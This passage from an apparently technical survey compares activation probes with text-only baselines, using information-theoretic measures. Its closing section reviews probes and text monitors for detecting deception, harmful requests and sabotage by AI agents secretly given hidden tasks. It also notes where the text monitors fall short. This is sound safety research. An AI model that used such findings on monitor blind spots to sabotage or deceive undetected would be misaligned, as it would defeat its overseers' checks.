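| Second | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the random tags took 75% more bits to send. Accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order for eight of ten probe designs, and code length for none. Changing only the random seed could reverse the accuracy ranking of the first and second layers, but their code lengths remained clearly different. The variational code gave similar results and also removed unneeded units from the probe. On the first layer, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

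Code length also separates trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy does. For semantic role labeling (working out who did what to whom), sending the labels took 381 kilobits with the word vectors alone, 365 with a version of ELMo that had random weights above the word vectors, and 212 with the trained version. Accuracy was 84.4% with the random version and 91.9% with the trained one.

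Like selectivity, a short code does not show that the answer was missing from the text, since a tag that can be predicted from a single word takes few bits to send. Comparing layers comes closer to showing what a representation adds. On about 950,000 words, the code was 96 kilobits long with ELMo's first layer and 173 with the word vectors, a saving of 77 kilobits, or roughly 0.08 bits per word. But the word vectors represent each word alone, so this comparison does not measure what the layer adds beyond the whole sentence.

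The method is still in use. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) includes description-length probes. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) applies the online code to fine-tuning, where a model's parameter count is a poor measure of how complex its learned rule is.

### The case for the best possible probe

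These methods all treat a probe that learns too much as a problem. Pimentel and colleagues disagree. Let T be the tag and R the activation. Any probe q gives a lower bound on the information that the activation holds about the tag:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

where H_q is the probe's average cost in bits per tag. The gap between the two sides is the probe's own error, so a better probe gives a better estimate, and one should always use the best one available. On this view it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe learned the task, because a probe can't extract what the activations don't contain.

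They also object to control tasks. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the task doesn't much resemble language. The best possible solution is a lookup table, and there is nothing to learn beyond the training labels. Memorizing words is also part of knowing a language, so they see no reason to prefer probes that are bad at it.

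In place of random labels they propose control functions. A control function c takes the activation and throws away everything except a chosen baseline, such as the identity of the word. The gain is

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

Because c(R) is computed from R, this equals I(T; R | c(R)), the information in the activation about the tag once the word is known. This quantity is much closer to added information than selectivity is, because it measures information beyond a stated baseline.

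Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. The baseline was fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits. The gain was positive in only five languages, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits. For labeling the grammatical relation between two words, the gain was positive in every language, but it was at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

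Then they applied the argument to their own measure. Since BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about the tag as the sentence does, the gain with perfect probes equals the information the sentence holds about the tag beyond what the word itself holds. That amount is a property of English, so it would be the same for any model that preserves its input, trained or not. Even a perfect probe therefore can't show that a representation adds information in this sense.

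The usual reply, which Pimentel and colleagues partly accept, is that researchers should measure how easy the information is to extract. Their own results support this. A negative gain is impossible in theory, so the Turkish figure means that the best of 50 probes could not extract all the relevant information from BERT. The reply seems right for measuring added information, because every reader has limited data and computing power. But it doesn't justify testing with a weak probe if the people who will use the explanation can run a strong one. Conditional probing, the subject of the next section, builds both these limits and the baseline into the measure.

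The same problem has come up outside probing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm by swapping its internal values and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complex. In their experiments, language models with random weights scored perfectly on this test for a task they could not perform. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so training again made the structure easier to extract.

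### Controls for large language models

Recent probes often predict one property of a whole text or answer, so there are no word types to relabel. Researchers commonly shuffle the labels between examples instead. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for probes that sort the evidence given to a model into three classes. Across 13 models, accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones, which is chance.

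A probe of any size should score at chance on test examples when the labels are shuffled. It can memorize a random tag for "walk" and reuse it when the word comes up in the test sentences, but a random label for one example doesn't help it predict the label of another. Shuffling can therefore reveal faults such as test examples leaking into the training set, but it doesn't measure how much the probe can memorize. The same limit applies to the control in *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which gives each question about an image a random answer letter. The paper's selectivity scores, above 25 points at one position in the model and under 10 at another, are therefore roughly accuracy minus chance.

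The gap between training and test scores shows memorization more clearly. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 probes with 1,024 hidden units. Of the 591 that fitted their training data almost perfectly, only 165 passed the paper's fairly lenient test on new data.

*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) derives a limit on how much a probe can memorize. If a probe's weights can store P bits and it trains on N random yes-or-no labels, its training accuracy can exceed 50% by at most an amount proportional to √(P/N). The paper concludes that high training accuracy on a large dataset must come from information in the model. This rules out memorization of random labels, but real labels are not random. If they follow from one word in the input, a small probe can learn them from activations that do little more than pass that word along.

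A more useful approach is to identify the likely shortcut and build the control around it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a chain of thought into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, which tests how well the probe can recognize positions. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. This preserves each position's success rate, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use position to predict them. The real probes beat this second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Unlike random tags for words, the second control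 measures how well the shortcut predicts the real labels.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, with a similar effect. On a bracket-matching task, control accuracy stayed at 0.24, the most a probe can get from position alone, while the real probes reached 1.000. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks don't suit the study of how models count characters in words, and instead keeps every test word out of the training set. The probe then can't look up a memorized word, though it may still use features that training and test words share.

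Untrained baselines have been applied more directly to large models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe to tell true from false statements about animals. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 AUROC, compared with 1.0 when the model had its trained weights. The model's training clearly mattered here, but a reader who knows about animals could also tell which statements are true by reading them.

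One random copy gives only one comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends using several and running the full analysis on each. If there are 20 random copies and the trained model beats them all, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The paper reports that, for probes, this kind of test eliminated some false findings and made other effects much smaller. Later work has applied the same idea to SAEs.

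None of these controls replaces a text-only baseline, and some recent studies run both. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports results for shuffled labels and for a classifier that sees only short character sequences from the text. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes to beat a word-frequency classifier by at least 10 points. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probes for the capabilities a user's query requires, and tests those probes on 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right about the disguised capability 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers using word sequences or sentence vectors from a separate text encoder. Those queries were designed to fool classifiers that rely on wording, so the gap doesn't show that a careful reader would also have been fooled.

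## Measuring the difference with conditional usable information

Conditional usable information measures, in bits, how much a source such as an activation adds to a baseline. Xu and colleagues introduced usable information, and Hewitt and colleagues extended it to predictors that already have a baseline.

### From log loss to added bits

The definition starts from a predictor family V, a set of permitted predictors such as all linear classifiers. A predictor f takes a source R, for example an activation, and assigns a probability to each possible value of a property Y. Its log loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct value, the same cost that Voita and Titov counted for sending a tag. The V-entropy is the lowest average log loss within the family:

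H_V(Y | R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[r](y)].

Here "inf" means the minimum, or the value that the losses approach if no single predictor reaches it. H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without any source, when a predictor can learn only how common each value is. Usable information is the improvement:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information, and activations can't beat the text. With a smaller family they can. The conditional form gives the predictor a baseline B in both terms:

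I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

When B is the input text and R is the explanation, this quantity is the information the explanation adds beyond the input for a reader who can use any predictor in V.

The theory puts one condition on the predictor family V, called optional ignorance. If a predictor in V gives certain answers when one of its sources is held at a fixed value, such as all zeros, V must also contain a predictor that gives those same answers whatever the source's actual value. Linear classifiers meet this condition because setting a source's weights to zero removes its effect on the output. The condition ensures that neither quantity can be negative, since a predictor given both B and R can always use B alone.

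For a numeric property, researchers can use R², the share of variance that a regression explains. Garg shows that if each predictor outputs a bell curve of fixed width around its guess, log loss is squared error plus a constant. Conditional usable information then equals the variance of Y times the rise in R² when the regression uses R as well as B.

### Subtracting separate scores

Suppose half the words in a text have tag 1 and half have tag 0. For 80% of the words, the word itself determines the tag. The other 20% are ambiguous and split evenly between the two tags. A representation reveals the tag for every ambiguous word and is blank for the rest.

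| What the probe receives | Loss on the 80% (bits) | Loss on the 20% (bits) | Average loss (bits) | Usable information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Word identity | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Representation | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Subtracting the separate scores gives 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 bits, which looks like a failure. Conditioning gives 0.2 − 0 = +0.2 bits, because the representation removes all the uncertainty that the word leaves. Accuracy shows the same pattern, at 90% with the word alone, 60% with the representation alone, and 100% with both.

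Hewitt and colleagues call the first method baselined probing and the second conditional probing. The two definitions differ by

[H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)] − [H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R)] = H_V(Y | R) − H_V(Y | B, R) = I_V(B → Y | R).

This is what the baseline would add to the representation. It is 0.8 bits in the example, and it can't be negative. So with well-trained probes from one family, subtraction never overstates what the representation adds. A positive gap is good evidence of added information, but a gap of zero or below is inconclusive.

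Pimentel and colleagues estimated their gain with one probe on BERT and another on fastText. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this is baselined probing in practice. The estimate of −0.13 bits for Turkish therefore does not show that BERT added nothing to the fastText vectors.

Some recent studies of language models still subtract a baseline's score from a probe's. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses a probe on a model's activations to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. The probe beat the strongest prompt baseline by 2.4 points overall and lost to it by 2.5 points on obscure questions, both within the noise. Despite that loss, adding the activations to the baseline might have improved its predictions.

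*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) also subtracts, comparing activation probes with probes on text embeddings from a separate model, gemini-embedding-2. To match the inputs, it cuts the text off at exactly the character where the activation ends. It states that even if the activation probes did better, this would not show that the text lacks the information.

### The recipe

1. Choose the property, the baseline and the predictor family before looking at any scores.
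2. For each example, save the baseline's features, the activation and the label, and set some examples aside for testing.
3. Train one probe on [B; R], the two vectors joined end to end, to minimize log loss.
4. Train a second probe of the same design on [B; 0], with zeros in place of the activation.
5. Compute both average losses on the test examples and subtract the loss of the [B; R] probe from the loss of the [B; 0] probe.

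The zeros are a placeholder that keeps the two probes the same shape. Any constant works, and so does training on B alone. One can subtract accuracies instead of losses, but accuracy doesn't change when a probe's confidence in a correct answer rises from 55% to 95%.

If the sources are pieces of text, a language model can serve as the predictor and read them in sequence. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* did this with BERT on posts labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. A list of 50 potentially offensive words carried 0.490 bits of information about the label. With the post's sentiment as a baseline, the words still added 0.482 bits, so very little of their information came from signaling a negative tone. REV and RORA, two measures covered later, apply the idea to written explanations.

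Hewitt and colleagues tried the method on ELMo, with its word-vector layer as the baseline and linear probes as V. They wanted to settle whether, as Hewitt and Liang suspected, the first layer looked better than the second at parts of speech only because word identity is easier to read there.

| Property | Subtraction, first / second layer (bits) | Conditioning, first / second layer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
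| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
| Part of speech, detailed English tags | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.13 |

For the 17 tags, the second layer has 0.16 bits by subtraction and 0.20 by conditioning, which puts it 0.04 and 0.02 bits below the first layer. The suspicion was about half right, because the second layer has lost some of the information in the word vectors but also has slightly less of the information that depends on context. In the sentiment row, the first layer scores higher by subtraction than by conditioning, which is impossible in theory, so differences of 0.01 bits in this table mean little.

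The correction mattered more in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with an embedding layer and twelve further layers. When measured by subtraction, information about parts of speech decreases in the later layers. Conditioning on the embedding layer showed that only the information already available from the word decreases, while the information from context remains much deeper into the network. Conditioning made the layers look more alike for grammatical relations and changed nothing for named entities and sentiment.

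### Scores for single examples

An average of 0.2 bits could mean a little help everywhere or a lot of help in a few places. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta introduced pointwise V-information to tell these apart. For an input x with correct label y it is

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y),

where g is the best predictor without the input and g′ is the best predictor with it. Averaging over the data gives the usable information. The same step works with a baseline, if g receives b and g′ receives b and r:

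PVI(r → y | b) = log₂ g′[b, r](y) − log₂ g[b](y).

Suppose a probe gives "nurse" a probability of 0.5 from the biography alone and 0.9 when the activation is added. If the user is a nurse, the activation adds log₂(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.85 bits. For another user, a paramedic, the activation lowers the probability of "paramedic" from 0.5 to 0.2, so it adds −1.32 bits. The average over these two users is −0.24 bits, because a confident mistake lowers the log score more than a confident correct prediction raises it.

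A negative value for a single example is normal and can help identify labeling mistakes. In a collection of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical, many of the examples with the lowest values reported in the paper looked mislabeled. "Cynthia chewed", for instance, was labeled ungrammatical and scored −3.5 bits.

Researchers can average the values over a slice of the data, such as all ambiguous words or all biographies of women. That average is not the usable information of the slice, because the predictors learned from the whole dataset. Retraining on the slice can fail badly, because if every example in it has the same label, there is nothing to predict and the usable information is zero.

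Values for single examples are more reliable when the data holds more usable information. When the task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, the values from different models correlated above 0.80. On the grammaticality data, which held less usable information, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.65. A good text baseline usually leaves few bits for an explanation to add, so conditional values for single examples probably need several training runs to be reliable.

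### The choice of predictor family

Hewitt and colleagues treat V as a hypothesis about how the representation encodes the property, and take no position on whether probes should be simple or powerful. A measure of the information an explanation adds should use a V that matches the reader who will use the explanation.

A more powerful family of predictors lowers both losses, so the difference between them can shrink or grow. It shrinks when the stronger predictor can infer the property from the baseline alone, and grows when only the stronger predictor can decode the representation.

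Garg's results on Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, show how much this matters. In Othello, a disc changes color when the opponent traps it. Garg measured how much adding activations improved accuracy over a baseline that recorded which player placed each disc but ignored these later color changes.

| Labels for each square | Linear probe on baseline | Linear probe on baseline plus activations | Gain |
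|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 0.768 | 0.767 | −0.001 |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 0.808 | 0.989 | 0.180 |

Both rows describe the same boards, and someone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other. But the translation swaps black and white each turn, which a linear probe can't do. A nonlinear probe on the activations alone reached 0.892 on the black and white labels, while the best classifier for the disc record, linear or not, reached about 0.80. The near-zero gain in the first row therefore reflects a limit of linear probes and doesn't show that the model failed to compute the flips.

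*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) also makes this point about comparing two networks, whose representations can differ under a restricted predictor but be equivalent under a more flexible one. The paper connects conditional usable information to stitching, in which researchers train a small map from one network's activations into the upper part of another. The increase in log loss over the second network's normal loss is the usable information that the second network's activations hold beyond the first's. This measure could help test whether a target model's activations contain usable information that another model's activations on the same text lack.

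### Overfitting and negative estimates

Nobody observes the V-entropies themselves. A trained probe is one member of the family, so its expected loss on new data is at or above the family's lowest loss. Writing e_B and e_BR for the excess losses of the two probes,

estimate = I_V(R → Y | B) + e_B − e_BR,

apart from sampling noise in the test set. The error can go in either direction. If the probe with both sources is the worse trained of the two, the estimate is too low and may fall below zero. If the baseline probe is the worse one, the activations get credit for its poor training. Both probes therefore need the same care.

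The longer input is the usual cause of low estimates. An activation can have thousands of numbers, and with a few hundred examples some of them will match the labels by chance. Log loss is particularly sensitive to this overfitting. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models for ten passes over the data, the usable information on test examples was lowest at the end, though accuracy had dropped only slightly from its peak. The models had begun to give the right label less probability well before they started choosing the wrong one. Log loss on validation data is therefore a better guide than accuracy for deciding when to stop training, because accuracy drops too late.

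Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, encountered the problem on a small dataset. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 135 groups of physics problems, each group varying one detail that didn't affect the answer, such as the floor area of the laboratory. They then predicted in which groups the model's confidence in the right answer would drop noticeably. A baseline that combined nine simple measurements, including the uncertainty of the model's next token, scored 0.705 AUROC. A classifier using that uncertainty alone scored 0.727, so adding the other eight measurements didn't improve the predictions and may have made them worse.

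Adding activations to the nine measurements raised the score by 0.067 to 0.772, with a 95% interval for the gain from −0.001 to 0.137, which just includes zero. Against the simpler baseline, which scored higher, the gain was only 0.045. A weak or overfitted baseline can therefore inflate a conditional comparison too, so it helps to check that the combined baseline scores at least as well as its best single part.

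Xu and colleagues proved a limit on the estimation error when the number of examples N is finite. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|true value − estimate| ≤ 4ℜ_N + 2M√(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

The first term, ℜ_N, grows with how easily the family fits random noise, and M is the largest absolute value a log probability can have. Mutual information has no comparably practical guarantee in high dimensions, but this bound is still too loose for most probing results. With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and no probability below about 0.7% (M = 5 in natural units), the second term alone is 0.24 natural units, or 0.35 bits, which is more than the entire part-of-speech gain in ELMo. Resampling the test examples, as Mishra and colleagues did with whole groups of problems, gives a more useful interval.

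Training a large predictor is not guaranteed to find the best member of its family, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes in measuring usable information with language models. A slightly negative estimate, like the −0.001 for Othello, is best reported as it is, with its interval. Rounding negative values up to zero before averaging over layers or properties gives a positive average even if the explanation adds nothing. A strongly negative estimate means training failed and the comparison has to be redone.

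### A word is a weak baseline

The ELMo and RoBERTa results condition only on the word-vector layer, so the 0.20 bits in ELMo's second layer are information beyond what the word alone provides. A reader with the whole sentence could probably find much the same information in the surrounding words.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, report results for both kinds of baseline. They predicted how strongly audiobook readers stressed each word, on a three-level scale computed from the recordings. A linear probe on the activations of Qwen3.8 27B was right for 66.7% of words, compared with 62.9% for the same probe on the model's embedding layer and 62.0% for a table of each word's usual stress level. Using the activations therefore improved accuracy by 3.8 points over using the word's embedding alone.

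But a small recurrent network that read the whole sentence, with a random vector for each word and no language model at all, reached 66.6%. The same kind of network on Qwen's activations reached 67.8%. With a baseline that reads the whole sentence, the lead drops from 3.8 points to 1.2. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis prefer the linear comparison because the recurrent network learns much of the task by itself. That is a good reason if the question is what the activations contain. If the question is what they add for someone who has the text, a classifier that learns the task from the text is exactly the competitor to beat. (These are separate scores, so the true addition could be larger than 1.2 points.)

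They also conditioned on the word without a combined probe. For each of 948 words that readers stressed in some places and not in others, they measured how well each method separated the stressed occurrences from the unstressed ones. The word's identity can't help here because it is the same in every occurrence. The probe on the activations scored 0.69 on average, where 0.5 is guessing, and the probe on the embedding layer scored 0.52, about what we'd expect from a method that sees only the word. This approach is easy to carry out and explain, but it requires a baseline whose values recur many times. Full texts hardly ever recur, so the combined probe is the practical choice for them.

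Other work uses no baseline. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025), for example, tracks usable information across the layers of Llama-family models. This tracking can show which layers make an answer easier to extract, but it doesn't measure an advantage over a good reader of the same context.

Garg recommends measuring a ceiling as well as a baseline, because the room for improvement can change from one dataset to another. Garg trained small transformers to pool the results of several scientific studies, then tested them on data with noisier studies. The activations supplied about 95% of the possible gain over a simple baseline both before and after the change. The gain in R² from adding the activations fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the gain available from the full input, using the same linear predictors, also fell, from 0.62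 to 0.33. Without the ceiling, the model's representation would have seemed much worse on the noisier data. For most properties of natural text nobody knows the ceiling, so a drop in conditional information between datasets is hard to attribute to the model.

### Information that exists only in combination

Suppose a user's message lists three job offers, and a tool reports that the model favors the second option. Neither the report nor the message alone indicates which job the model will recommend, but a reader who has both can tell. Researchers call this synergy.

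The partial information decomposition, which *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable* (2014) sets out, divides what two sources hold about Y into a redundant part that both have, a part unique to each, and a synergistic part that only the combination has. Rearranging its definitions gives

I(R; Y) − I(B; Y) = unique to R − unique to B,

I(R; Y | B) = unique to R + synergy.

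Subtraction leaves out synergy. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) discusses a case in which two sources share one bit about Y, and a second bit is available only from the pair. Each source alone provides one bit, so subtracting one amount from the other gives zero. Conditioning on one source gives one bit, which is the right value for a reader who already has that source and is offered the other.

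The added bit doesn't show that the representation encodes the property by itself. In the job offers example, the activation may encode only a position in a list, with the text supplying the rest. Training a third probe on R alone helps tell these cases apart. If that probe predicts no better than label frequencies alone would, while the combined probe clearly beats the baseline, the gain comes from the combination. The choice of family V also matters, because a linear probe adds up the contributions of its inputs and so misses any synergy in which one input reverses the meaning of another.

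## Probes that claim to read what a model knows or intends

Some probes predict facts about the target model itself, such as whether its answer will be right, how its reasoning will end, or whether it is lying. They are appealing for safety because a probe that detected lies from activations could catch some that a reader of the conversation would miss. The text-only baseline is a reader of the same transcript.

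### How question difficulty passes for self-knowledge

A correctness probe predicts whether the target model will answer a question correctly, usually from the activations at the end of the question. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions about capital cities right but only 20% of questions about village mayors, and a test has equal numbers of each. A classifier that only tells the two kinds of question apart reaches an AUROC of 0.85, even though it can't predict which of the mayor questions the model will answer correctly.

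*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes three such shortcuts in common test sets. One is the subject area, as in the example. Another is the form of the question, because a model that guesses on either-or questions is right half the time. The third is incomplete answer keys. If a key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a probe can learn which kinds of question tend to have incomplete keys.

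To measure the combined effect, Seo and colleagues gave the questions to sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, this classifier scored 0.826 using only the text of the questions, while a probe on LLaMA's activations scored 0.888. When the training and test questions came from different subject areas, the text classifier dropped to 0.576 and the probe to 0.703.

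They attribute the remaining difference to the model's awareness of its own knowledge, which is too generous. sBERT is tiny and stores few facts, so it can't detect how obscure a name is, and a more capable model given only the question would probably close some of the gap. Another of their comparisons comes closer to measuring added information. They asked LLaMA to answer in one word and used the probability of its first token as a confidence score. On unfamiliar subject areas, this confidence alone scored 0.731, and adding the activations raised the score to 0.761. On the original split, adding them raised it from 0.692 to 0.890. Most of that larger gain probably reflects the subject of the question, which a single confidence number can't convey.

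### Another model's activations as a control

A second language model is a stronger control than a small encoder because it also represents which names are obscure and which sums are hard. Ashuach and colleagues used this control along with a text encoder about the same size as their target models. As described earlier, the target's own activations had an advantage only on factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The 5% reported there is a share of the possible improvement. With a larger fourth model included, the advantage in AUROC was between 0.015 and 0.034 on two of the factual datasets. On a third, it was statistically significant for only one of the four models.

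Even this small advantage may be inflated. The two models' results are always opposite on the selected questions, so anything the control probe learned about the other model's success biases it toward the wrong answer. This bias makes the mathematics result more convincing, because the target's own activations showed no advantage there even against a weakened control. In factual tasks, the advantage was near zero in early layers and grew with depth, which Ashuach and colleagues connect with memory retrieval. But the other model's signal about its own success would presumably grow with depth too, which would increase the bias. A cleaner test would add the target's activations to the other model's and score the combined probe on all the questions.

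The way researchers collect training data can also cause a correctness probe to measure question difficulty instead. If they sample answers from the model and label each one right or wrong, the right answers come mostly from questions the model usually answers correctly, and the wrong ones from questions it usually gets wrong. *Inside-Out* (2025) warns that a probe may then learn whether the model can answer the question, rather than whether a particular answer is correct. It recommends training on questions the model usually answers correctly, using wrong answers the model itself produced.

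### The model's own output as a baseline

Before crediting a probe with finding hidden knowledge, researchers should check what the model's output already shows. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems about whether a conclusion followed from some premises. In half of them it did not, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its activations told valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for argument forms absent from the probe's training data. Word overlap between premises and conclusion scored 0.759, and a general text encoder scored 0.642.

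The probe on the small model shows that this model had computed a verdict that its answers didn't reflect, which looks like a strong case of a model knowing more than its output shows. But the probe adds little for anyone who wants to know whether the conclusion follows, because a better reader can work that out without it. Phi-3.5-mini, a larger model, answered 92% of the problems correctly when asked, and a probe on its activations scored 0.990.

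Most of that verdict was already visible in the model's logits, the scores it gives every possible next token before it answers. The difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The score for "yes" was higher in every case, but moving the cutoff for the difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the activations. The probe outperformed the logits by 0.076 for the smallest model, 0.010 for a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.008 for one with 8 billion.

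Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, which is closer to how people use them. Ten simple features of the visible answer, including its length and format, predicted correctness better than a probe on the 4-billion-parameter model (0.947 against 0.818), and combining the two did not improve the prediction. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, so the errors were visible in the answers. Earlier labels based on keyword matching had made the activations look more informative than they were, because keyword matches depend on the answer's surface features.

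Results may differ for remembered facts. Villuri and colleagues report that *Inside-Out* found a 40% relative gap between judging candidate answers from hidden states and judging them from the model's output probabilities. That would fit the small advantage Ashuach and colleagues found for facts.

### Predicting what the model will write

If a recipe begins by preheating the oven, most readers expect the word "bake" further down. A probe that predicts "bake" from the activations at the first line therefore isn't evidence that the model planned the word. Language models learn to predict text from earlier text, so both that earlier text and the model's activations are bound to carry information about what comes later. A claim about planned output needs a comparison with a predictor that is given only the text, up to the same token as the probe.

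Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, included such a predictor. The study used a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers several times for each token. Kirin had the model solve logic puzzles and trained a probe to predict, from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, whether its eventual answer would be right. Earlier versions of the study used everything up to the line marked "final answer", but in 56% of a sample of 1,557 answers the reasoning had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so Kirin moved the cutoff earlier.

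With the early cutoff, the probe scored 0.758 on answers that had not yet stated a conclusion, while the model's confidence in its own tokens scored 0.515. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions to test whether difficulty could explain the gap. On these, confidence plus six facts about the question, such as its length and the number of proof steps, scored 0.681. Adding the activations raised this to 0.734, a gain of 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). When the baseline also included a word-frequency classifier that read the same 48 tokens, the gain from the activations was 0.014 (interval −0.023 to 0.050).

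This comparison can easily go wrong, as it did with the earlier combined probe. Kirin had compressed 24,576 activation values and a handful of simple features together before fitting the classifier. In one dataset, the simple features kept 0.011% of the weight, so the combined score was effectively the score of the activations alone. The fix was to compress only the activations and add the simple features afterward.

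Difficulty can't explain everything the probe detects. Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty fixed, and the probe ranked the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. But the word-frequency classifier did so in 75% of the same pairs, and a fine-tuned text model in 72%. All three seem to detect answers that rush to a wrong conclusion. The probe did much better when the wrong answer was the first to state its conclusion (76%) than when it was not (52%). The study covers one small family of models, and the same test was inconclusive on school mathematics and on a second version of the model.

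### Deception and misuse: probe against reader

For deception and misuse, probes are usually compared with a language model that reads the conversation and judges it. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for probes that tell honest from deceptive responses. According to Apollo Research's page *All Science Papers*, GPT-4o did about as well from reading the same transcripts, and the researchers had spent more effort improving the probes than improving this baseline.

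Three later studies made the comparison on a larger scale. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for conversations in which a model's mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, looked for requests for help with cyberattacks. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, looked for sabotage by AI agents that had been told to carry out a hidden task alongside their official one.

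| Study | Measure | Best probe | Best text reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Cases caught at 1% false alarms | 43% | 55% |
| Kramár and colleagues | Weighted error (lower is better) | 2.38% | 2.04% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, SHADE-Arena | AUROC | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, BashArena | AUROC | 0.980 | 0.976 |

In the first two studies, the property is visible in the text by design. GPT-4o assigned the high-stakes labels by reading the conversations, and security experts curated and labeled the basic attack requests. A good enough reader could in principle reproduce those labels, so the probes can save the work of reading but can't reveal anything the text doesn't show. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models they tested, but in their results Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did better than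 every probe.

The probes beat the text monitors only in the sabotage comparison, where their margin at low false-alarm rates is larger than the AUROCs suggest. With 1% false alarms, the best probe on the agent Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a text monitor built on Kimi K3. But the text monitors saw neither the agent's system prompt nor its reasoning, while the agent's activations depend on everything it was given, including the instruction to pursue the hidden task. Some of the probes' advantage could therefore come from text the monitors couldn't see. Several strong commercial models also did poorly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests. The result supports using probes when a monitor can see only actions, but it does not show what they would add for a reader with the full transcript.

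### Combining the probe with the reader

McKenzie et al. and Kramár et al. also combined their probes with text readers in cascades, where the probe scores every conversation and a language model reads only those with inconclusive scores.

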